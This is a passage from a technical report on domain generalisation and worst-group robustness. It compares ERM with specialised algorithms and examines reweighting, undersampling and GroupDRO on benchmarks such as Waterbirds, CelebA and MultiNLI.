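| Actions in different kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Motor faults from vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM and that none is consistently best. The first conclusion seems too pessimistic, because three of the eight methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) beat ERM in all ten of the paper's comparisons of average accuracy across tasks and combinations of inputs. On motor faults, MOOSA beat ERM by 7 to 9 points in each of the four hidden operating conditions. MOOSA also trains the network to reconstruct one kind of input from another and to reassemble shuffled pieces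 of several inputs.

However, the rankings changed a lot between tasks. MBCD was the best method for recognising kitchen actions from video and sound, but it did worse than ERM on motor faults and sentiment. The figures for the best rival are also somewhat optimistic, because that rival was chosen after seeing the test results.

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, September 2026) reported a much larger study of a single application. They trained models to recognise activities such as walking or climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors, then tested them on a new dataset or with the phone in a new position on the body. They crossed thirteen training objectives, including ERM, with four networks, five ways of initialising them and four architectural options. With three seeds and a search over settings, this came to 410,400 runs.

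No objective was significantly better than ERM overall, and several were significantly worse on new datasets. ERM++ came closest to beating it. ERM++ keeps ERM's loss but trains the final classifier first, fine-tunes the rest in a controlled way and averages the parameters over training. Its 0.8-point lead on new datasets was not statistically significant. The 2025 paper on ERM++, which Zhu and colleagues quote, reports that the method outperformed earlier versions of ERM and all recent specialised methods on DomainBed. Careful training can therefore help as much as a new objective.

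Napoli and Borin did find significant gains when they changed more than the objective. DDG, a module that adapts the network's filters to each input, improved accuracy on new datasets by 1.4 points with ordinary ERM. DDG and ERM++ together gained 2.9 points, more than the sum of their separate gains. For new body positions, the best combination also included pretraining on unlabelled sensor data and gained 4.9 points. Napoli and Borin ranked these combinations by test accuracy, so an engineer choosing without test data should expect smaller gains.

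### Whether gains shrink on strong backbones

Large pretrained networks have raised accuracy on DomainBed considerably. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (Lyou, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) compared algorithms on several backbones against a baseline of linear probing, which freezes the backbone and trains only a linear classifier on its features. The table shows each algorithm's gain over this baseline on five DomainBed datasets, in percentage points. ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet, and CLIP on 400 million captioned images.

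| Algorithm | Gain on ResNet-50 | Gain on CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MIRO | +1.9 | −2.0 |
| GESTUR | +3.4 | −0.2 |
| RISE | +4.3 | −4.2 |
| VL2V | +4.3 | +2.0 |
| Lyou and colleagues' method | +11.4 | +10.6 |

Linear probing rose from 64.0% on ResNet-50 to 75.7% on CLIP, a larger improvement than any of the first four algorithms achieved on either backbone. RISE and VL2V train a network to imitate CLIP, so they can add less when the network is already CLIP. Some algorithms designed for CLIP still gained up to 3.5 points.

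Lyou and colleagues' own method is a clear exception to the shrinkage. It assigns each class a fixed vector, which CLIP's text encoder produces from a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", and trains the image network to place every example of the class close to that vector. Part of the gain comes from the language knowledge in these vectors. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, ResNet-50 reached 58.3% with text vectors and 36.4% with random ones. But on Office-Home, even random vectors beat the best rival method, 76.6% to 74.4%, while text vectors reached 79.0%. Fixed targets, combined with a loss that pulls examples of a class together, apparently help even when the targets carry no meaning.

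Zhu and colleagues tested a simpler intervention and found that its gains shrank with larger backbones. They trained linear classifiers on frozen image features from PACS, with or without a short description of the image's style. On the small version of DINOv2, a backbone trained without labels, the description raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0%. On the large version, it raised accuracy from 96.1% to 96.3%. On CLIP, the gain fell from 0.4 points to zero. This matches their theory, in which a flexible enough model needs no description if one classifier is best for every style.

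High averages on strong backbones don't mean that the models can handle anything unfamiliar. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how well CLIP had learned each test image before any further training. Their score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for the image and its features for the name of the correct class:

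$$s(I,T) = \frac{\langle f_I(I), f_T(T)\rangle}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}.$$

Models trained on other domains had nearly perfect accuracy on images with high scores, but their accuracy could be almost zero on images with low scores. The score predicted accuracy much better than whether the pretraining data contained a similar-looking picture. Teterwak and colleagues used it to split five DomainBed datasets in two. Every algorithm they tested did poorly on the low-scoring part, and recent algorithms did no better there than older ones. On the high-scoring part, some algorithms beat a model trained on the test domain.

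A benchmark score can therefore reflect what the backbone learned in pretraining rather than what the algorithm added, so *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends comparing algorithms on networks trained from scratch or pretrained without labels. That is sensible for researchers, but an engineer who has a strong backbone should test ERM on it, because an algorithm that beats ERM on ResNet-50 may not beat it on the stronger backbone.

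### Why ERM is hard to beat

Besides good pretrained features, part of the explanation is that ERM uses the training data efficiently. Hiding one of DomainNet's six styles leaves five for training. Suppose these were equally large and GroupDRO put half its weight on the hardest one, dividing the rest evenly. Its weighted averages would then be as noisy as ordinary averages over 64% of the data. The extra noise is worthwhile only if the hardest training style is a better guide to the hidden style than the others are.

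Rival algorithms also make assumptions that may be false. Some try to make the features follow the same distribution in every domain, which causes errors when a class is more common in one domain than in another. Suppose half the patients at one hospital have a disease and a tenth of the patients at another do. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, a classifier that uses them must predict the disease at the same rate $p$ in both. Its error rates are at least $|0.5-p|$ and $|0.1-p|$, which add up to at least 0.4. Its error rate therefore averages at least 20% across the two hospitals, even if the disease is obvious from every scan, whereas ERM has no such limit.

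DomainBed includes a variant of DANN, C-DANN, that avoids this problem by matching features within each class rather than the overall distributions. It averaged 66.1%, slightly below DANN's 66.4%, and did not beat ERM.

Zhu and colleagues give a more general explanation. Suppose the new domain comes from the same population of domains as the training ones. Among all classifiers that use only the input $x$, the one with the lowest expected error chooses the label

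$$f^*_{\text{pool}}(x) = \arg\max_k \; P(Y=k \mid X=x),$$

where the probability is an average over domains. Pooled ERM estimates exactly this classifier. CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO use the domain labels during training, but they too end up with a function of $x$ alone, so given enough data and domains they can't have a lower average error. They can still win when there are few training domains, when the new domain is unlike all of them, or when accuracy on the worst domain matters more than the average.

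If the correct label depends on the domain, a model can do better by using information about the domain at test time. Zhu and colleagues call this situation posterior drift. Suppose two equally common groups of annotators rate sentences as positive or negative, each group gives its preferred label with probability 0.8, and the groups prefer opposite labels for 40% of sentences. On those sentences, a pooled classifier is wrong half the time, while one that is given the annotator's group is wrong 20% of the time. Using the group reduces the overall error by $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$, or 12 percentage points.

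They prove that the reduction is at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$. Here $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels once the group is known, and $\epsilon$ is the probability that two independently drawn annotators call for different predictions on the same sentence. In the example $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, so the theorem guarantees 6 of the 12 points.

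In an experiment with real annotators who often disagreed, pooled ERM and GroupDRO both reached 49.1%, CORAL 48.4% and IRM 48.1%. ERM with a description of the annotator added to the input reached 90.5%. Such a large gain is unusual. D3G, another method that used the same descriptions, reached only 54.2%. On the Amazon reviews, adding other reviews by the same person raised ERM's accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%. An engineer who suspects posterior drift should look for useful information about the new domain before trying another objective.

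### Accuracy on the line

Some researchers think ERM looks strong because the benchmarks omit the shifts that hurt it most. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, start from a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also tend to have higher accuracy on the shifted test data. If models were exploiting a harmful spurious correlation, relying on it more should instead raise accuracy on the training distribution and lower it on the shifted data.

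The invented Waterbirds models A and B show the opposite pattern. A, which relies more on the background, is more accurate than B on the training mixture but less accurate when the groups are balanced. A benchmark made up of such cases would reward algorithms that ignore the background. Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on a spurious feature, and under those conditions accuracy on the line disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show accuracy on the line, so they conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations.

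*Spawrious* (2023) similarly criticises DomainBed because, apart from Colored MNIST, its datasets contain no explicit spurious correlations. The choice of algorithm also had its greatest potential effect on Colored MNIST. With settings chosen on the test domain, which is impossible in practice, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%, but all nine algorithms scored about 52% when settings were chosen on the training domains.

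*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) disputes the common argument that harmful spurious correlations must be rare in practice because accuracy on the line appears in so many datasets. Accuracy on a test set is an average over its parts, so a rise in one part can hide a fall in another. If each extra point of accuracy on the training distribution goes with a gain of 1.5 points on half the test images and a loss of 0.5 points on the other half, overall test accuracy rises by 0.5 points and the benchmark shows accuracy on the line.

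Their method, OODSelect, searches standard test sets for images on which the relationship is negative. It found coherent subsets of this kind in widely used benchmarks, sometimes containing more than half of the test images. Chance is a less plausible explanation for large, coherent subsets, although a search through many subsets will find some negative relationships by chance. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to reverse the relationship.

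Given this objection, ERM's good averages are a reason to start with ERM when a new domain differs in style, equipment or location, but they are weak evidence about a dataset like Waterbirds. The objection also doesn't show that the rival algorithms work when a harmful correlation is present. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested this by adding artificial correlations to medical data and reversing them at test time. Specialised algorithms beat ERM significantly only when the correlation was extreme and ERM did worse than chance. Even then, they did far worse than a model trained without the correlation.

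More data can also reduce the advantage of specialised algorithms over ERM. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared ERM and IRM models trained on a version of Colored MNIST with a model that was given only grey digits and so could not use colour. With 500 training examples, ERM reached 69.0%, IRM 72.0% and the grey-digit model 82.0%. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 90.0%, 91.0% and 93.0%. The paper argues that algorithms that use group information are most promising when the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, as in Waterbirds, and less promising for the subtle, complex shifts typical of DomainBed.

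## Resampling and reweighting the training data

In Waterbirds, the simplest way to use group information is to make the four groups count equally in training. Reweighting changes how much each photograph's loss counts, oversampling repeats photographs from small groups, and undersampling discards photographs from large ones. All three train the network to minimise the average of the four group losses, but they can produce very different networks.

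### Three ways to balance Waterbirds

Suppose there are $n$ training examples in $G$ groups, with $n_g$ examples in group $g$. Reweighting multiplies the loss of every example in group $g$ by

$$w_g = \frac{n}{G\,n_g}.$$

Every group then has the same total weight, $n/G$, and the average weight is 1. The table shows the weights for Waterbirds and what the two resampling methods do to each group.

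| Group | Photographs | Weight | Copies of each when oversampling | Kept when undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 1 | 56 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.51 | 19.0 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.41 | 62.5 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.13 | 3.3 | 56 |

Oversampling every group to the size of the largest turns 4,795 photographs into 13,992. Engineers rarely store the copies. They usually fill each batch (the examples used for one parameter update) by drawing photographs at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights. A batch of 128 then has an average of 32 photographs from each group.

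An ordinary batch of 128 contains an average of only 1.5 waterbirds on land, and 22% of such batches contain none. Reweighting with ordinary batches gives the same update as oversampling on average, but the update varies more from batch to batch, because the rarest group is missing from some batches and its examples have a weight of 21.4 in the others.

Undersampling keeps all 56 photographs of waterbirds on land and a random 56 from each of the other three groups. That leaves 224 photographs, or 4.7% of the data, for training with ERM.

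### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make an average noisier. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally noisy average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{G^2}{\sum_g 1/n_g} = \frac{16}{0.0245} \approx 652.$$

If the loss has the same variance in every group, the reweighted average over all 4,795 photographs is as precise as a plain average over 652 photographs split evenly between the groups. The 56 waterbirds on land account for 73% of the reweighted average's variance. Adding 56 more of them would raise the effective sample size from 652 to 1,026, while adding unlimited landbirds on land would raise it only to 660.

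Undersampling often does as well as reweighting or better, even though its effective sample size of 224 makes its estimate of the average group loss about 1.7 times as noisy. This is because the weights used in reweighting can stop affecting what a large network learns.

### When weights stop working

For any fixed model, the expected loss on a random undersampled set equals the reweighted loss on the full set. But training searches for the model with the lowest loss, and a large network can bring the loss on every photograph close to zero. Weights determine which examples a model fits best when it can't fit them all, so they have little effect when it can.

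Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, start from a result about logistic regression on separable data, which some linear classifier labels perfectly. Multiplying the parameters of such a classifier by a constant greater than 1 reduces the loss without moving the decision boundary. The parameters therefore grow without limit, and the examples closest to the boundary come to dominate the loss. The boundary converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap to the nearest examples. This final boundary depends on where the examples are, not on their importance weights.

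A small example shows the weights fading. Put one class at $x=-1$ and the other at $x=+1$, give the second class 62.5 times the weight of the first, and fit the classifier $wx+b$ with the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. For large $w$, the total loss is approximately

$$62.5\,e^{-(w+b)} + e^{-(w-b)},$$

which is lowest at $b = \tfrac{1}{2}\log 62.5 \approx 2.07$. The boundary is therefore at $x = -2.07/w$. It lies at −0.41 when $w=5$ and at −0.04 when $w=50$, close to the unweighted boundary at 0.

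Byrd and Lipton tested whether nonlinear networks behave the same way. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) they had no clear effect. Removing images of one class did change the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

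*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this effect formally. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to weights that change during training, as in GroupDRO. Its simplest case is a linear model with squared loss, more parameters than examples and linearly independent inputs. Each update adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and only one such combination fits every label. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero therefore reaches the same solution as ERM.

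"Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM" proves that very wide networks make almost the same predictions whether they are trained with reweighting or with empirical risk minimisation, provided that the example weights settle at positive values, the learning rate is small and training continues indefinitely. Practical training does not fully meet these conditions, because real networks have finite width and engineers stop training after finitely many steps, when the example weights can still have an effect.

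### Memorising the rare groups

The maximum-margin argument explains why reweighting and ERM can give the same model, but not why that model does badly on rare groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, attribute the poor performance to memorisation. They trained reweighted classifiers of increasing size on Waterbirds, using features from a fixed ResNet-18. A model using 90 random combinations of those features had a worst-group error of 17.7% on the training set and 26.6% on the test set. Models large enough to fit every training photograph had a worst-group test error of at least 42.4%, although their average error was lower.

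On CelebA, where they varied the width of a network, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The largest ones exceeded 60%.

Their explanation is that training favours the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. Suppose a network could recognise 90% of the birds from general features and had to memorise the rest. Relying on the bird would mean memorising about 480 of the 4,795 training photographs, while relying on the background would mean memorising only the 240 in which the background doesn't match the bird. Reweighting doesn't change either number. In the undersampled set, relying on the background would mean memorising 112 photographs and relying on the bird only about 22, so training would favour relying on the bird.

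They proved a version of this for a linear model with many noise features, which the model can use to memorise individual examples. The proof applies only when exceptions make up at most about one example in 2,000, compared with one in 20 in Waterbirds. Their simulations used one in ten and showed the same pattern. When they balanced the groups or removed the spurious signal, larger models did better on the worst group.

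Undersampling also had the predicted effect on real images. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small reweighted network's.

Discarding data can also help when there is no spurious attribute. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) points out that in one dimension the maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the most extreme examples of the two classes. A larger sample usually contains more extreme examples. The largest of 3,498 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.1 for the largest of 56. With classes of these sizes, the boundary therefore moves about 0.67 standard deviations towards the smaller class.

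If the class centres are eight standard deviations apart, this bias makes errors on the smaller class about 14 times as common as with a boundary at the midpoint. Cutting the larger class to 56 examples removes the bias, but reweighting would not, because it leaves the extreme examples in place. If the classes follow uniform distributions, undersampling makes no difference, because large samples reach close to the edge of the range whatever their exact size.

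### How to restore the effect of the weights

Early stopping works because the example weights influence the decision boundary before the network's parameters become large. The right time to stop depends on the network and the example weights. Byrd and Lipton found that BERT, a language model usually fine-tuned for three or four epochs, took more than 100 epochs to stabilise under extreme weights. Reweighting can therefore have a real effect in an ordinary fine-tuning run.

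An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared parameters to the loss, also preserves some of the effect by keeping the parameters small. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not help. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, did, though they could not fully explain why.

The L2 penalty must be strong enough to stop the network from fitting its training data almost perfectly. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a wide network trained with squared loss and an L2 penalty still reaches a training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The engineer therefore has to accept some training error, and the correction depends on the strength of the penalty as well as on the weights.

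Zhai and colleagues also point to losses that fall as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. With a loss of $1/m$ in the two-point example, the best ratio of the two margins is $\sqrt{62.5}\approx7.9$ for every $w$, so the boundary stays at −0.78 as $w$ grows. Logit adjustment instead requires larger margins for small groups.

### When undersampling is minimax optimal

Undersampling discards the extra majority examples, but *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2022) shows that in the worst case no algorithm can gain much from them. The paper considers two classes and one numerical feature between 0 and 1. The training set contains $n_{\text{maj}}$ examples from a majority group and $n_{\text{min}}$ from a minority group, the algorithm is given each example's group, and the test set contains equal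 proportions of both groups.

Under label shift, the groups are the classes. The only restriction on each class's density is that it changes gradually, by no more than the distance between two points. An algorithm's excess risk is its expected error above that of the best possible classifier. For every algorithm $A$, some pair of densities makes this excess at least

$$\frac{1}{600}\; n_{\text{min}}^{-1/3}.$$

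The lower bound does not depend on the number of majority examples, because even if the majority density were known exactly, an algorithm would have to estimate where the minority density is higher. Chatterji and colleagues also show that a classifier that divides the feature's range into bins and trains on undersampled data has an excess risk of order $n_{\text{min}}^{-1/3}$. Undersampling is therefore minimax optimal, which means that no algorithm can improve on its worst-case excess risk by more than a constant factor.

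A similar result holds when the groups have different inputs but the same relationship between input and label, provided that the two groups' inputs overlap little. With more overlap, majority examples also provide information about the inputs on which the minority group is tested.

The theorem describes only how quickly the error can fall. With 56 minority examples, the lower bound on the error is just 0.04 percentage points, and halving that bound requires eight times as many examples. Real problems may also have structure that the worst case excludes. For example, a network trained on thousands of landbirds on land can learn what landbirds look like on any background. Chatterji and colleagues accept that an algorithm could beat undersampling by exploiting such structure. But in their experiments on image classes of unequal size, extra majority images improved accuracy only marginally,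 while extra minority images helped a lot.

### How simple balancing compares with complex methods

The most direct test of these ideas is *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), which compared four balancing methods with ERM, GroupDRO and Just Train Twice (JTT). JTT trains one network, then trains another on data in which the examples the first got wrong are repeated. The datasets included CivilComments, which contains online comments that may be toxic, and MultiNLI, which contains sentence pairs in which one sentence may contradict the other. In MultiNLI, the spurious attribute is a negation word such as "never".

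For each method and dataset, the study tried 50 random combinations of settings with five seeds each. It selected settings and stopping points by worst-group accuracy on validation data with attribute labels. Its reweighting changes how often training draws each example, which is oversampling in this report's terms. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
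|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| JTT | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Class oversampling | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Class undersampling | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Group oversampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group undersampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| GroupDRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

GroupDRO had the best average over the four datasets, 80.5%, compared with 78.8% for group undersampling and 78.4% for group oversampling. Its lead came entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group undersampling averaged 82.2% and the other two methods 81.3%. GroupDRO's advantage on MultiNLI was the only statistically significant difference among the three methods that use group labels. Undersampling also trained about seven times as fast as GroupDRO.

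Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing overcorrects on MultiNLI, because only about 7% of its examples contain a negation word. The network has to learn a lot from the remaining 93%, but undersampling leaves only 9,126 of the 206,175 sentence pairs. This is a conjecture, and the comparison does not rule out other explanations.

On Waterbirds, this ERM network reached 85.5% worst-group accuracy without any balancing, compared with 60.0% for the standard ERM network described earlier. The validation labels probably account for much of the difference, since selecting settings without them reduced ERM's worst-group accuracy by 15.6 points on average.

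Class undersampling did worse than ERM on three of the four datasets. In Waterbirds, it reduces the number of landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 and the expected number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. It discards rare examples but leaves the correlation between bird type and background in place.

Idrissi and colleagues also compared results when they selected only among models with weak weight decay (a form of L2 penalty) and no early stopping. The average worst-group accuracy of group oversampling fell from 78.4% to 66.4%, only 2.3 points above ERM under the same restriction, while that of group undersampling fell by 1.5 points, to 77.3%. This fits the theory well, as do the best settings for Waterbirds, which stopped oversampling after about three epochs and undersampling after about 175.

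If an epoch consists of 4,795 draws, three epochs of group oversampling draw each waterbird on land about 64 times but include only about 64% of the landbirds on land, so oversampling with early stopping partly works by undersampling the landbirds on land.

### Whether exact balance is the right target

Balancing groups to equal size can reduce accuracy if future data will resemble the training mixture. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's dependence on a spurious feature and its test loss on the training distribution, so using the feature can lower that loss.

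Training data need not be balanced, even when the test data are. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, analysed a model in which the label and one attribute each produce a normally distributed feature. For each of 117,649 training mixtures, they calculated the average group accuracy of the best linear classifier for that mixture. Exact balance gave 0.921, and a tenth of the mixtures gave at least 0.918.

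No mixture can beat exact balance in this model, because balanced training data have the same distribution as the test data, but some mixtures do equally well. If the classes are equally common and the attribute is independent of the label, the best classifier ignores the attribute, however common the attribute is overall. In Waterbirds, an engineer could keep 56 photographs on land and 184 on water from each class. This set has 480 photographs instead of 224 and includes all 240 exceptions, and the background still carries no information about the bird's class.

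Pan and colleagues also derive the direction of change to an existing mixture that raises average group accuracy fastest. They tested it on a synthetic version of Waterbirds, starting from a mixture for which their theory predicted a large advantage over balancing. Worst-group accuracy was 36.6% after oversampling to exact balance and 54.1% after oversampling to their unbalanced target. Their undersampling results contain an error, since the average group accuracy at exact balance (77.7%) is lower than the worst-group accuracy (83.7%). The method also needs estimates of how easily a network can separate each attribute, and these may be inaccurate.

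The Gaussian calculation assumes unlimited data. With limited data there is another reason to stop short of full correction, which Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, analyse for two groups. Let $\pi_{\text{tr}}$ and $\pi_{\text{tgt}}$ be the minority group's shares of the training and target populations, and $\lambda$ its share of the total weight in training. Their bound on the excess error adds a cost for training on the wrong mixture to a cost for noise:

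$$B\,(\pi_{\text{tgt}}-\lambda)^2 + \frac{V}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad \text{with} \quad \frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}} = \frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{n_{\text{maj}}} + \frac{\lambda^2}{n_{\text{min}}}.$$

Here $B$ and $V$ are constants that depend on the problem, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. The bound is lowest at

$$\lambda^* = (1-\gamma)\,\pi_{\text{tgt}} + \gamma\,\pi_{\text{tr}},$$

where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The best weighting is therefore a compromise between full correction and none. It moves closer to the training mixture when the minority group is small or when similar models suit both groups. In Waterbirds, weights halfway between the training shares and equal shares would raise the effective sample size from 652 to about 1,850.

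The measured gains from partial correction are small. In a simulation where the minority group made up 10% of the training data and 50% of the target population, a minority weight of about 30% worked best. Its log loss was 0.542, compared with 0.556 for full correction and 0.551 for ERM, but these differences are smaller than the standard deviation between runs. In a test on census income data with 500 training examples, 1% of them from the minority group, accuracy was 82.3% with partial correction, 81.3% with full correction and 82.1% with ERM. Partial correction seems most useful for avoiding the instability of full weighting.

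Asiaee and Aryan assume a known target mixture and a regularised model with a single best solution. Their result doesn't directly apply to worst-group accuracy, or to a network that fits all its training data, where partial weights would lose their effect just as full ones do. An engineer can choose $\gamma$ by cross-validation.

### Signs that a method is failing

Reweighting is failing when the network classifies every training example correctly and its worst-group validation accuracy has fallen from an early peak. Idrissi and colleagues saw such declines in several of their long runs, while group undersampling stayed more stable. The engineer can test whether the weights still affect the network by retraining with much larger weights for the rare groups. If the predictions barely change, the weights are no longer effective, and the options are earlier stopping, a stronger L2 penalty or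 undersampling.

When oversampling fails, the model typically has near-perfect training accuracy on the repeated examples but poor validation accuracy on the same group. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?*, traced this to irrelevant details in the repeated images. Class-balanced sampling raised test accuracy from 65.8% to 90.8% on handwritten digits with very unequal class sizes, but lowered it from 39.1% to 34.1% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs have varied backgrounds.

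They then coloured the digits, using ten colours for each common class and one colour for each rare class. Balanced sampling did worse than ordinary sampling on both common and rare classes. Heatmaps showing which image regions influenced a prediction can reveal this problem, and pasting new backgrounds onto the repeated images can reduce it. Repeating 56 photographs of waterbirds about 62 times each carries the same risk.

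Undersampling fails when too little data remains to learn the task. Accuracy on the large groups falls, and results vary widely with the random choice of which examples to keep. In published results collected by Chatterji and colleagues, undersampling reached 53.1% on a class-imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, against 59.5% for the best method. An engineer can check for this problem by training on half of the undersampled set. If accuracy is much lower than with the full undersampled set, the network is probably short of data, and discarding fewer examples or using early-stopped oversampling may work better.

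## GroupDRO: training on the worst-off group

Reweighting and resampling fix each group's influence before training, using only the group sizes. GroupDRO instead adjusts the weights during training, according to the model's current loss on each group. A large group can therefore get more weight than a small one if the model does worse on it.

### The minimax objective

Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on group $g$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. GroupDRO looks for the parameters that make the highest group loss as low as possible:

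$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta).$$

On the right, $q$ ranges over all mixtures of the groups, with $q_g$ the share of group $g$. The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it reaches that term when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, or on several groups that tie for it. Minimising the highest group loss therefore minimises the worst average loss that any change in the group shares could produce.

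Suppose a Waterbirds model has a loss of 0.05 on landbirds on land, 0.6 on landbirds on water, 1.2 on waterbirds on land and 0.2 on waterbirds on water. The ERM objective is then 0.12 and the GroupDRO objective is 1.2. Cutting the loss on waterbirds on land by 0.1 lowers the GroupDRO objective by 0.1 but the ERM objective by only about 0.001.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the parameters, some fixed set of group weights gives the same solution as GroupDRO. But finding those weights requires solving the GroupDRO problem first, and neural networks have non-convex losses, for which such weights may not exist. Suppose training can end in one of three solutions, whose losses on two groups are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). Under any fixed weights, at least one of the first two has a weighted average loss of 0.5 or less, while the third always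 has 0.6, so weighted training never selects the third. GroupDRO does, because the third solution's worst-group loss is 0.6 and that of the other two is 1.

### One step of the algorithm

GroupDRO starts with equal weights and updates them together with the model. Each step has five parts:

1. Sample a batch of training examples from the groups.
2. Compute the average loss $\ell_g$ of each group in the batch.
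3. Multiply each group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta\,\ell_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
4. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Update the model to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g \ell_g$.

The table shows one update of the weights for the losses above, with an illustrative step size of 1.

| Group | Loss | Starting weight | After multiplying | New weight |
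|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

If the losses stayed the same, waterbirds on land would have 65% of the weight after two steps and 94% after five. In practice, the extra weight tends to reduce that group's loss, and the weight then moves towards whichever group now has the highest loss.

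An earlier version of the algorithm selected the group with the worst average loss at every step. Sagawa and colleagues found that this could be unstable, so their version shifts the group weights gradually. Their algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of epochs.

### Why GroupDRO needs regularisation

GroupDRO's changing weights, like fixed weights, can lose their effect once a network fits all its training data, because every group's loss is then close to zero.

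Sagawa and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and with BERT on MultiNLI. They trained with standard settings, with an L2 penalty at least 1,000 times the usual strength, or with early stopping after one epoch for images and three for text. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Dataset | Training | ERM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
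| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, GroupDRO barely improved worst-group accuracy over empirical risk minimisation on CelebA and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, it improved it by 17 points, even though both methods' networks fitted every training photograph. This gain is an exception to the general failure that Sagawa and colleagues describe, perhaps because the group weights influenced the network before the training losses vanished.

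A strongly regularised network has to make some errors on the training data, and the objective determines which groups they fall in. With the strong L2 penalty on Waterbirds, the ERM network classified only 35.7% of its worst training group correctly, compared with 97.5% for the GroupDRO network. Accuracy on the training groups also generalised better to new photographs. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger L2 penalty did not.

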